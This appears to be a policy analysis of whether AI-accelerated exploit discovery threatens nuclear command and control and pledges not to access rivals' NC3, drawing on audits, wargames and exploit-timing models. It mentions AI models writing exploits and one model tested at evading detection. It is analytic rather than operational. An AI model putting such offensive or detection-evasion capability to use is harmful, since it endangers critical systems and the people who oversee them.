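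None of this required AI. An attacker who can log in with a default password has little need for a model that discovers zero-days, although an agent could try default passwords on many more systems at once. The auditors also thought the known vulnerabilities were only a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every programme and its tests did not cover everything a sophisticated adversary might do.

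The audit is weaker evidence about NC3 itself. It covered weapons in general, and Lin uses it mainly as evidence about aircraft and missiles. He notes that the Pentagon considers its nuclear communications network fairly secure today but expects it to face more threats in future. The findings are also eight years old, and the Pentagon may have fixed many of the problems. The defence law for fiscal year 2018 required the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control every year. Those assessments would be far more informative, but they are presumably classified.

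### The SharePoint intrusion of 2025

In 2025 intruders exploited SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to get into the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In a short training note apparently about this incident, the Royal Australian Air Force blames China and says the attack exposed vulnerabilities in nuclear infrastructure. That description is loosely true, but it could easily make readers think the hackers had got near the launch system.

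The NNSA is part of the Department of Energy and maintains the warheads. The Department of Defense runs the delivery systems and NC3. An intruder on an NNSA document server would have to get from the office network to the agency's protected weapons networks, and even then would still be outside the department that sends launch orders. There is no public evidence that the SharePoint intruders reached NC3.

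The agency had a similar incident in 2020, when the SolarWinds attack spread through a product that many government bodies used. The Energy Department said at the time that the malware had reached only business networks and had not affected the NNSA's essential security functions. Lin was wary of this assurance because, in many specialists' experience, business and mission networks are often not fully separated. An NNSA office computer is still far removed from a missile crew, but outsiders have to trust the agency's account of part of that separation.

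An office network can still be useful to an attacker. It may hold the staff names, supplier lists and delivery schedules that A would need to choose a contractor or technician to target, and AI can sort through such material quickly. The weapons complex is also worth attacking for its own sake. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so its scientists rely largely on computer simulation to judge whether old warheads still work. An attacker who subtly altered the programs or data could mislead them about the arsenal without breaking into NC3.

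### Disarming a rival and frightening it

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on a country being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An attacker could in theory prevent retaliation by destroying all the other side's weapons, intercepting its missiles, or disabling its NC3 so that no order gets through.

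NC3 is hard to disable because it has so many parts. The US network consists of more than 150 systems, Lalwani told 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy added that countries run their systems on different frequencies and with different software, and that some may not use digital technology at all. Some command bunkers lie at least 700 metres underground, the two write in a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). Malware would have to disable many NC3 systems almost simultaneously, since an obvious attack on one would alert the people running the rest.

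Even a completely successful intrusion might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to fire. They open it if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the national leadership was dead.

A's chance of blocking every launch order falls quickly as B adds channels. To use invented numbers, suppose B can send the order through ten independent channels, and A has a 90% chance of blocking each one when it wants to. A's chance of blocking all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. To have a 95% chance overall, A would need to be about 99.5% sure of blocking each channel. No sane leader would start a nuclear war with a 35% chance of avoiding retaliation, and even with a 95% chance it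 would be reckless.

Discovering the intrusion is much easier than blocking every channel, because B needs to find only one implant. If B has just a 5% chance of finding each of A's ten implants, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one. With twenty channels and twenty implants, A's chance of blocking everything drops to 12%, while B's chance of finding something rises to 64%. Winter-Levy likewise says that an attacker would probably need persistent access to NC3, which risks detection and retaliation.

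The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, which may become less true. If ten channels use the same commercial network device, one flaw could expose all ten. Standardizing NC3 would therefore remove some of the protection it now gets from its mix of different systems. Discoveries are not independent either, because once B finds one implant, it knows what to look for elsewhere.

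AI probably improves A's chances on each digital channel and makes it practical to try more of them. It has not obviously made implants harder to find, since GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evading detection in Irregular's tests.

A state could also frighten its rival on purpose. In one of Lin's scenarios, nation A has planted malware on some of nation B's nuclear delivery platforms. During a crisis, A gives B enough clues to find a few of the implants, then claims to have planted many more. B cannot easily tell how much of this is a bluff, so a few real implants would make it doubt its whole force, even if A could not disarm it.

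The strongest objection to Winter-Levy and Lalwani may be that they wrote too early. Their interview took place more than four months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and they already called cyber operations the biggest uncertainty in their assessment of NC3. They also accept that if AI improves faster than a rival can adapt, the rival's forces could be vulnerable for periods. The 2026 results make it more likely that A could get into some part of B's network. But those results do much less to reduce the need to rehearse an attack or to make channels that don't run on software vulnerable, so Winter-Levy and Lalwani's conclusion about disarming attacks probably still holds.

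More recently, Pimpale (2026) argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could cause deterrence to fail even if nobody ever broke into an NC3 network. According to the paper, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then build enough hardware to make a disarming strike realistic, while its rivals struggled to build countermeasures in time.

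However, AI can threaten a no-access pledge without threatening a country's ability to retaliate. It only has to help someone get into one poorly isolated system that the other side counts as nuclear.

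## Does cheaper exploit discovery make secret access more tempting?

Under a no-access pledge, each government gives up something that its rival could secretly keep. The argument that AI makes this sacrifice harder has four premises:

1. Access to a rival's NC3 is valuable, both for warning of an attack and for limiting the damage in a war.
2. AI lowers the price of that access.
3. The rival faces the same prices.
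4. A state that abstains will therefore fear that it is the only one abstaining.

### What would the access be for?

An implant at State B's relay could warn State A of launch preparations, perhaps before any satellite saw B's missile units move.

The other purpose is damage limitation, the military term for reducing the harm that an enemy's nuclear weapons would do in a war. States usually plan to do this by destroying the weapons before launch and intercepting any that are launched. Interfering with NC3 could help A destroy weapons before launch, because if a missile unit receives its orders an hour late, A has another hour to find and strike it.

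Damage limitation can be useful without the near-perfect success that a disarming attack needs. In the invented example of ten channels, A had only a 35% chance of blocking all of them. But if each channel served a different missile unit, A would on average silence nine of the ten units. A leader who believed that war had already begun might badly want to do that. This may partly explain why the American experts in the Carnegie dialogue did not want to give up a means of limiting Chinese escalation.

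Both benefits are easy to overrate. Even one unit that A fails to silence could destroy several cities. If B suspects an intruder, it may let local commanders fire without orders from the capital, or plan to launch sooner, and either could increase the damage to A. A's warning is limited to what B sends through the relay, and B could send false messages for A to read. These problems make access less valuable, but a government that expects to lose ten cities would probably still want access that could save one.

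### Was price ever the obstacle?

Governments could afford exploits long before 2026. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017), a study for the US research organization RAND, concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. It attributed most of the price to scarcity rather than labour. For a state attacking NC3, the exploit may also be a small part of the total cost, since the attackers still have to reach an isolated network.

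AI has more effect on how many exploits a state can have. In RAND's data, developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Anthropic used its model to turn a known Linux flaw into full control of a machine in under a day, for less than $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. At that price, A can look for ways into hundreds of products that B might use, and keep spare exploits.

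The laboratory results probably overstate the model's ability somewhat. Mythos Preview produced working Firefox exploits in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%), but the testers had removed the browser's sandbox and other defences, and Help Net Security notes that nobody had independently replicated the test.

False alarms could add to the cost of finding exploits. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic did not disclose how often the model's unfiltered reports described flaws that didn't exist. If there are thousands of false reports, skilled people still have to sort through them. That would be a bigger burden for a small criminal group than for an intelligence service, which already employs such people.

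Small Wars Journal's *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (2026) goes further and predicts that vulnerability discovery will outpace repair and give attackers persistent rather than occasional access to military networks. It offers no data for this prediction and doesn't discuss NC3.

### Would the rival have the same tools?

By May 2026 anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities (Schneier on Security, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Anthropic expected open models and foreign programmes to match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months (Krishnan, *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, 2026). Kimi K3's results in July suggest this forecast was about right for moving through networks but probably too early for writing exploits.

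Two states, A and B, with the same model could have very different chances of getting into each other's NC3. If B's network is full of commercial products and A's is old and custom-built, the model helps A more than it helps B. A government whose own companies build the best models may also have a lead of several months.

The premise still holds in a weaker form. A only has to believe, not know, that B's tools are as good as its own, and B has strong reason to keep its tools secret.

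### Does fear of being the only one matter?

A's implant in B's network does not remove B's implant from A's. If A is worried about B's access, the obvious remedy is better defence. So the fourth premise needs a reason why A would want access more if B had it too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that access is worth 2 to the state that has it and harms its target by 5. If states A and B both abstain, each gets 0. If both break the pledge, each gets −3. If only A breaks it, A gets 2 and B gets −5. A is better off by 2 if it breaks the pledge, whatever B does, so it would cheat even if it had no fear that B would.

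Now suppose that A gains 2 from breaking the pledge if B is also breaking it, but loses 1 if B is keeping it. This could happen if A wanted access mainly because it feared that B would cripple A's command network at the start of a war, and otherwise valued the calm that a working pledge brought. A would then keep the pledge if it trusted B to keep it, and break it otherwise.

A pledge is much more likely to work in the second case, because evidence that B is complying gives A a reason to comply too. In the first case, such evidence doesn't change what A wants to do, and only the risk of getting caught might restrain it. Real governments probably have both motives. Damage limitation looks more like the first case, since A would want the ability to silence B's missile units whether or not B has an implant of its own.

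### Use it now or save it?

A must also decide when to use an exploit. If A uses it, B may notice and fix the flaw. If A saves it for a more important occasion, someone else may find the flaw first.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple model of this choice. In each period, say a year, the holder of an exploit learns how much it could gain by using it now. This gain is the stakes, s. The holder doesn't know what future stakes will be, only how likely different levels are. The model has three other ingredients:

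- P, or persistence, is the chance that an exploit still works next year if the holder doesn't use it.
- S, or stealth, is the chance that it still works next year if the holder does use it.
- w is the weight the holder gives to next year compared with this year.

Call the exploit's total value V. Using it now brings s plus whatever future value survives, which is wSV. Waiting brings only the future value, wPV. The holder should therefore use the exploit when s is greater than

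T = w(P − S)V.

This formula for the threshold follows directly from Axelrod and Iliev's equation for V, though they don't print it. T is the future value the holder gives up by using the exploit today.

In one example of the model, a die roll sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of survival. If P is 10%, the holder should use the exploit on any roll, because it will probably be gone next year anyway. If P is 100%, the holder should wait for a 4 or higher.

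To apply this to a no-access pledge, let "using" the exploit mean entering B's relay. An exploit that A merely stores doesn't break the pledge. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, w is 0.95 and S is 0.2. A then enters with probability 1 − T in any year, and the average stakes when it does are (1 + T)/2. Putting these into the equation for V and simplifying gives

(1 − wP)V = (1 − T)²/2.

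If B's side is slow to find and fix flaws, P might be 0.95. Then T = 0.7125V and 0.0975V = (1 − T)²/2, which gives a threshold T of about 0.60 and a value V of about 0.84. If B's side patches faster and P falls to 0.60, then T = 0.38V and 0.43V = (1 − T)²/2. The threshold falls to about 0.25 and the value to about 0.66.

Faster patching makes the exploit worth about a fifth less, which gives A less reason to look for one. But if A already has one, it should now enter the relay in 75% of years instead of 40%, because a saved exploit is more likely to stop working before A uses it. This is bad for a no-access pledge, since a government that would have stored its exploit, and so kept its promise, now has a reason to use it before the flaw is patched.

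Axelrod and Iliev predicted something similar in 2014, when they considered the growing market for zero-days. They expected more searching to lead to more rediscovery, where a second party finds the same flaw. Exploits would then not last as long, and holders would use them sooner and for smaller stakes.

### What if the next exploit is nearly free?

Their equation for V does not allow for replacing a lost exploit. That was reasonable when skilled people needed weeks to build a good one, but it may no longer be. The simplest way to add replacement is to suppose that whenever A loses an exploit, for whatever reason, it has a 50% chance of getting another at no cost before the next year.

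If P is 0.60, A used to lose an unused exploit 40% of the time. A now replaces half of the exploits it loses, so its chance of having a working exploit next year rises from 0.60 to 0.80 if it leaves the current one unused, and from 0.20 to 0.60 if it uses it. Then T = 0.19V and 0.24V = (1 − T)²/2, so the value V is about 1.23 and the threshold T is about 0.23.

| Case | Chance of having an exploit next year if unused | Chance if used | Value V | Threshold T | Share of years in which A enters, if it has an exploit |
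|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow patching | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Fast patching | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Fast patching, 50% chance of replacement | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 0.23 | 77% |

Replacement more than makes up for the faster patching. Faster patching mostly hurts a holder who waits, while replacement helps both that holder and one who has just used its exploit and would otherwise have an 80% chance of losing it. In this example, a 23% chance of replacement would be enough to bring the value back to the 0.84 it had under slow patching.

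The numbers are invented, so the exact results don't matter much. AI affects both quantities, and the temptation depends on which changes more. A's exploits lose value if AI mainly helps B find and fix flaws, but A can treat each exploit as disposable if AI mainly helps A find new ones.

The more flaws software contains, the more easily A could replace one that gets fixed. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* suggests that people treated flaws as sparse only because their tools found them slowly. If a product has 6,000 flaws, fixing one changes almost nothing. New versions of commercial software also keep adding flaws. An old command system whose code rarely changes gains few new ones, so its owner could in principle fix most of what an AI model finds and leave A with few replacements.

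### Why nuclear access strains the model

In the model, when A loses an exploit, it loses nothing else. But if B finds an implant in its nuclear relay, it may raise its alert level or conclude that an attack is coming. A 10% chance of harm ten times as large as A's biggest possible gain is an expected loss of 1, which is more than the exploit's entire value of 0.66 under fast patching. A cautious government might therefore stay out even if breaking in is the better choice in the model.

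In the model, each year's stakes are also independent of the previous year's. But crises between nuclear powers usually build over days or weeks, and B would watch its networks more closely as tension rose. A would therefore be most likely to lose its access when it most wanted it. Axelrod and Iliev say that linked stakes would matter over very short periods, but they leave this link out of the model.

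Nuclear stakes are also extremely uneven, with many quiet years and perhaps one terrible one, and this favours waiting to use an exploit. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a holder whose unused exploit never expires should wait for a 5 instead of a 4. The case for waiting applies best to sabotage, which A would save for a war. It applies less to spying, because A wants to know what normal traffic looks like before a crisis starts.

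Lost access is also harder to replace. A new exploit for B's network device won't get A back into the relay if A had to wait for a technician to carry the old exploit inside. Even if A finds a replacement within a year, it may come too late for a crisis that lasts ten days.

Finally, the model has only one player. A pledge has to deal with two rivals who can each exploit the other, a case Axelrod and Iliev left for future work.

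### How long did exploits last before AI?

Ablon and Bogart had unusually good data on how long zero-day exploits last. A private group they call BUSBY gave them information on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of which the public still didn't know about. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after someone found the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

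In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stockpile, which gives a P of about 0.94, close to the slow-patching case above. The average life of 6.9 years gives a P of about 0.87 if exploits expire at a constant rate. Exploits the group had bought lasted only 1.4 years on average, which gives a P of about 0.49. So even before AI, some exploits expired as quickly as those in the fast-patching case.

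Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap among flaws reported to software makers. In *Taking Stock*, they examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that 12.7% had been reported by two or more independent parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android phones. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

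These figures don't contradict RAND's, because the two groups were looking for different things. Someone hunting for a reward may report the first serious flaw they find. BUSBY wanted flaws it could turn into lasting exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest it also used different search methods.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, not how often a foreign intelligence service found them in secret. This gap is serious for a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's maker, because a foreign service that secretly found the same flaw could use it against that government's citizens. The gap matters less for the timing model, because A's exploit keeps working after a third country finds the flaw, unless that country reports it or gets caught using it.

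### Do different AI systems find the same flaws?

In early 2026, the security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, according to Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps with those reports (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). He said the team had received two or three a week about two years earlier. It was also seeing duplicate reports daily, which he said had never happened before.

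In May, Linux kernel creator Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" in bug reports from people using the same tools. New kernel documentation describes AI-found bugs as ones that several researchers find at once, often on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The project now requires people to report such bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

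Other projects had similar experiences. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaw during its embargo, the period when developers privately prepare a fix. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that the file-sharing project Samba received more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. This is one developer's impression rather than a count, but it is well above the 12.7% in the older data.

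Part of the increase comes from more people searching. If the number of searchers doubles, the number of pairs who might find the same flaw roughly quadruples, even if each searcher is no more likely than before to find any particular flaw. The cause makes little difference to A, because its exploit stops working once B installs the fix.

A controlled test found much less overlap. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, took six flaws that Anthropic's model had found, or very probably found, in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and FFmpeg. They gave three other models the files containing the flaws, without describing the flaws. Each model tried each task three times, and the models found the right flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts.

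GPT-5.5 accounted for five of the six successes. It found the FreeBSD flaw on all three attempts and one of the FFmpeg flaws on two. A Claude model found the FreeBSD flaw once, and Kimi K2 found none of the listed flaws. No model found the OpenBSD flaw, the Linux flaw or the other two FFmpeg flaws when assigned them, although GPT-5.5 came across one of those two FFmpeg flaws while looking for a different flaw in the same file. The models usually settled too soon on other suspicious code and missed the real flaw.

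The test probably understates what a determined searcher could do. Each stage of an attempt had a limit of 15 minutes and 30 tool calls, while Anthropic had used many parallel runs. Two of the models may also have been old by then. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives is dated May 2025, and Kimi K2's identifier suggests that it was about as old.

The security company Semgrep got a similar result in *Needles and haystacks*. Existing models did not reliably find the right flaws even when testers pointed them to the right function. They succeeded reliably only when given a precise description of how the flaw worked, which a rival searching from scratch wouldn't have.

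The maintainers' reports and the controlled tests are consistent if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Many people with similar tools quickly find the easy ones, while the hard ones stay hidden until a better model is available. A flaw A found with a public model in widely used open-source code might therefore last only weeks. One A found with an unreleased model, in software few others can examine, could last until rivals catch up. A should assume that several of its exploits may stop working together when a company releases a stronger model.

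### Will the access still work when A needs it?

A state that breaks its pledge in order to prepare for war needs its access to work on a particular day, perhaps years later. An unused exploit with a 95% chance of surviving each year has a 77% chance of surviving five years, but if the annual chance is 60%, the five-year chance falls to 8%.

A route into NC3 may also depend on several exploits in a row. Axelrod and Iliev judge that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably had low persistence because it relied on four different zero-days. If A needs four exploits and each has a 95% chance of surviving the year, the whole route has an 81% chance. If each has a 60% chance, the route has only a 13% chance, or 41% if A also has a 50% chance of replacing each lost exploit. Easier replacement can make a single exploit more valuable than before and still leave a long route unreliable.

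This is the best reason to think that AI could make a pledge easier to keep. A would risk discovery every year for access that it probably wouldn't have in the crisis it was preparing for. War planners couldn't count on that access, and A's leaders might reasonably decide that it wasn't worth breaking a promise for.

A could try to avoid this problem by entering early and leaving an implant, since fixing the flaw that let A in doesn't remove software already installed. Faster repair therefore protects the pledge much less if B fixes the flaw without also searching for implants.

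B also has to install the fixes. Bagnall describes engineers whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades to their cloud software, while the programs on their own workstations update automatically. A nuclear relay is presumably more like the cloud software. He adds that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a published fix, so every fix that B is slow to install could give A a new way in. Some flaws, which Ablon and Bogart call "immortal", never get a fix because the maker has stopped supporting the product.

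The evidence on repair speed gives B some reason to worry. An older study cited by Axelrod and Iliev found that about 30% of disclosed vulnerabilities still had no patch after a month. A later RAND study found that vulnerabilities in IT infrastructure, which would probably include network devices like the one at the relay, lasted about three years on average, longer than those in other kinds of software. Krishnan takes the backlog of unfixed Mythos Preview findings as a sign that defenders can't keep up, but he was writing nine days after Anthropic's announcement, when many developers had barely begun working on fixes. His point about systems that operators can't easily stop holds up better. An operator can't halt a nuclear reactor whenever a patch arrives, and B may be just as reluctant to take a missile relay offline.

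B can therefore make its network much less tempting. If B installs fixes within days and removes any implants it finds, A can't rely on having access in a crisis, even if A can find new flaws cheaply.

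## How do leaders behave when they hold or fear secret access?

Leaders may take risks because they believe their secret access will work, even if it would fail when they needed it. They may also take risks because they fear an intruder who isn't there. Governments don't publish records of such decisions about NC3, so the best public evidence comes from exercises in which people play leaders in an invented crisis.

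### A crisis with 580 players

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. They held sessions between May 2018 and May 2020 in countries including the United States, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. The US sites included the Naval War College, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons lab. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Only 15% called themselves cyber experts, and 16% nuclear experts.

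Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong nuclear neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, the neighbour had invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 actions that ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack.

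The organizers randomly gave each team an exploit against the neighbour's NC3, a vulnerability in its own NC3, both, or neither. They told teams with the exploit that it would probably succeed and would cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown period. Teams with the vulnerability read almost the same description of an exploit the neighbour held against them, and were told there was no clear fix.

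| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert, first scenario | Attacked the neighbour's NC3, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30% (combined with the row below) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30% (combined with the row above) | 0% |

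### What teams did with an exploit

In the first scenario, 45% of the teams that had only an exploit used it. Teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often, and some of their players said the vulnerability had held them back. In the second scenario, nearly all the teams that had both attacked. Mutual vulnerability might help two states keep a pledge in a mild crisis, but the game gives little reason to expect it to restrain them once a war has started.

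Players most often said they used the exploit to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought the exploit was less likely than other options to escalate the crisis, partly because it was covert.

The exploit also changed the rest of the war plan. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign, an effort to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on a cyberattack against NC3, 19 combined one with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four did not include one. One team with an exploit intended to cut off the neighbour's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional forces, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

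No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and in the second only teams with an exploit did. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* lists 24 teams with only an exploit in the second scenario and 26 with both an exploit and a vulnerability, so the percentages represent about five and three teams respectively. If having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all eight teams that used nuclear weapons would come from those 50, out of 97 in total, would be about 0.4%. The exploit therefore probably did matter, but we can infer very little from the difference between five teams and three. The gap in nuclear alerts in the first scenario amounts to about six teams and could easily be due to chance.

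Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. That is only partly convincing, because the organizers had told the players with the exploit that it would probably work. The teams without an exploit are better evidence. Just over 30% of them planned to attack the neighbour's NC3 in the second scenario, even though the organizers had told them they had no access to it. But they may have got the idea from the response form, which listed a cyberattack on nuclear command among its 16 options.

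### What vulnerable teams did

In the game, no team cited fear of a cyber vulnerability in its plan as a reason for a nuclear attack, although a common worry is that a government that doubts its NC3 will fire its nuclear weapons while it still can. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second scenario, and none used nuclear weapons. In these teams, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. One player explained that they had doubted whether their deterrent was real.

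Many teams did, however, look for ways to retaliate without a working link to the capital. Some planned to authorise lower-level commanders to launch, and others wanted to automate retaliation. One team would have let commanders fire nuclear weapons in response to a successful attack on NC3, even if there had been no nuclear attack, and would have told the neighbour about this policy. Schneider and colleagues take this from the written plans and give no count, so it is unclear how common it was.

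Delegating launch authority protects against an intruder who blocks orders, but it makes ordinary faults more dangerous. If the US crews who lost contact with their missiles in 2010 had been under standing orders to retaliate for an attack on NC3, they would have had to work out very quickly whether a fault or an enemy had caused the loss.

### Would a president do the same?

The game took about three hours, no opponent responded to the teams' plans, and nobody would die if a plan failed. A real president would face more pressure to be careful and could ask whether anyone had rehearsed the attack. The exploit was also much better than a real one is likely to be, because Schneider and colleagues deliberately simulated a worst case. They concede that such a capability is unlikely unless the target has a highly centralized network with few backups.

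These problems affect all four groups, so the comparisons between groups are more reliable than the percentages. We can reasonably infer that leaders with a promising exploit would be tempted to build a bolder plan around it, but not that 82% of presidents would use one.

The game also tested sabotage during a crisis rather than quiet spying in peacetime, and none of the teams had promised to stay out of the neighbour's NC3. We therefore can't infer from it how many leaders would break a pledge, only that some would have a strong motive to do so once fighting began.

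### An advantage that A can't reveal

Suppose State A has an implant in State B's relay and B doesn't know. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that this may be the most dangerous case, even though B cannot misread an implant it hasn't found.

Their argument starts from an unusual feature of nuclear weapons. A state can show them off without making them much less useful. If B parades a missile through its capital, A learns that the missile exists but still can't reliably stop it. This openness helps both sides judge how bad a war would be and settle disputes without one.

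If A tells B about the implant in the relay, B can remove it, so A keeps quiet. In a crisis, A refuses to back down because it expects to cut B's missile units off from their orders, while B refuses because it thinks the orders will get through. Each expects the other to give way, and they may end up in a war that B would have avoided if it had known how weak its position was.

Gartzke and Lindsay also consider what happens if B finds the implant:

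- If B can't remove it quickly, B may accept a compromise because it now knows it is weaker. It may also decide to use its weapons before it loses control of them.
- If B removes it, the military balance is back where it was, but B has fresh evidence of A's hostility and the crisis may get worse.
- If there was no implant and B has misread a fault, B may still make concessions it didn't need to make, or escalate.

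They think the danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is more likely to get into the other's nuclear command systems and the weak one is less likely to notice. A large lead in AI could widen that difference.

A possible Cold War precedent is CANOPY WING, an alleged US programme that included plans to use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have used it alone, because the Soviet Union would have restored its communications and then expected an attack. It would have made sense only alongside a strike on Soviet nuclear forces. Nineteen teams in the wargame made the same kind of combined plan.

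The wargame supports part of the theory. Teams with an exploit became bolder, and teams that knew about their own vulnerability became more careful. The second result fits the suggestion that B might compromise if it found the implant. But the theory is about two governments misjudging each other, and the players had no live opponent.

A also has to be confident that its access will work, and that confidence may be hard to justify because A can't test an attack on the real network. Lindsay (2019) himself stresses that it is difficult to gain remote access to NC3 and control it covertly. If A's leaders understood this, they would have less reason to take risks in a crisis. The danger therefore depends heavily on what their intelligence services tell them.

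### When B finds the intruder

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) quotes nuclear policy specialist James Acton's argument that in a conventional war, both sides would have strong incentives to attack command systems that also serve nuclear forces. Each could badly damage the other's nuclear command while trying only to win the conventional war. Acton worries that a state that discovers such an operation might wrongly conclude that the enemy is preparing to destroy its nuclear weapons.

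Acton makes a similar point about espionage. A's operators may have entered the relay only to read about B's troop movements. But if B's technicians find them in equipment that also carries launch orders, B may reasonably suspect that A is preparing an attack.

Ben Buchanan, who has written a book on what he calls the cybersecurity dilemma, describes a different mistake. A knowingly breaks into B's sensitive network, but only to protect itself, because the best warning of an attack often comes from inside the rival's systems. B can't see A's motive and may respond by breaking into A's network for the same defensive reason. A then discovers B's intrusion and decides that its fear was justified. Neither government wanted to attack, but both now have evidence that the other might.

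A no-access pledge would stop this cycle if both sides kept it, while a promise not to attack NC3 would have no effect on it. The no-access pledge would help less with Acton's problem, since A's operators may not know that the relay has a nuclear role.

### Why hasn't hacking started more wars?

States have hacked one another for decades, and the record is much calmer than one might expect from these arguments. Schneider reviews studies of past incidents, wartime cyber operations, wargames and surveys. The studies generally find that cyber operations do not make crises more violent, and some find that such operations help calm crises.

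Researchers have offered several explanations. The physical effects of hacking are usually small or brief, as they were with Stuxnet. People also seem to react less emotionally to a cyberattack than to a bombing. Exploits are hard to create and maintain, which makes them poorly suited to making threats. When civilian and military users depend on the same systems, an attacker may hold back for fear of damaging something it needs too.

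Joshua Rovner, drawing on research with Tyler Moore, argued that states had used cyber capabilities openly and seen little blowback. Buchanan (2017) rejected this optimistic argument in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*.

The bigger difficulty is that the record contains little evidence about NC3. Schneider and colleagues note that researchers have no large collection of cases in which someone exploited a nuclear command network. Gartzke and Lindsay are sceptical of most warnings about cyberwar but treat NC3 as an exception. The record is therefore a good reason not to expect B to start a war over a hacked ministry, but a much weaker reason to expect B to stay calm if it finds an implant in its missile relay during a crisis.

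Past false alarms are also somewhat reassuring. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, has received false signs of a launch from faulty computer components, loose circuits and a training tape that someone loaded into a live system by mistake. Its officers discovered the errors in time. Schneider thinks the evidence so far shows that people are very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber vulnerability.

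### Fear without an intruder

B can come to fear an intrusion without finding evidence of one. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that because an attacker would try to stay hidden, nuclear states have to consider that someone may already be inside their systems.

North Korea may have been in this position. Some of its missile tests failed while the United States was looking for ways to stop its missiles with cyberattacks. A commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, notes that there is no concrete evidence that hacking caused the failures. But CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* argues that leaders must now consider that a cyberattack could disable their deterrent.

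News about AI can be enough to create this kind of fear. Suppose A and B are both keeping a no-access pledge, and B's officials read that an AI model has taken over AISI's hardened test network. B's network hasn't changed, but B now has reason to think A could get in more easily.

B's estimate of the risk that A is inside its system is the chance that A can get in multiplied by the chance that A would do so if it could. Suppose, for illustration, that B puts these at 10% and 50% before the pledge, which makes the risk 5%. If the pledge convinces B to lower the second figure to 20%, the risk falls to 2%.

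If the news about AI then leads B to raise its estimate of the chance that A can get in from 10% to 60%, the risk is 30% without a pledge and 12% with one. The pledge still removes three-fifths of the risk, which is a larger absolute reduction than before. But B is now more worried with a pledge than it used to be without one, even though A has kept its word. To bring the risk back to 2%, B would have to believe there was only about a 3% chance that A would cheat if it could.

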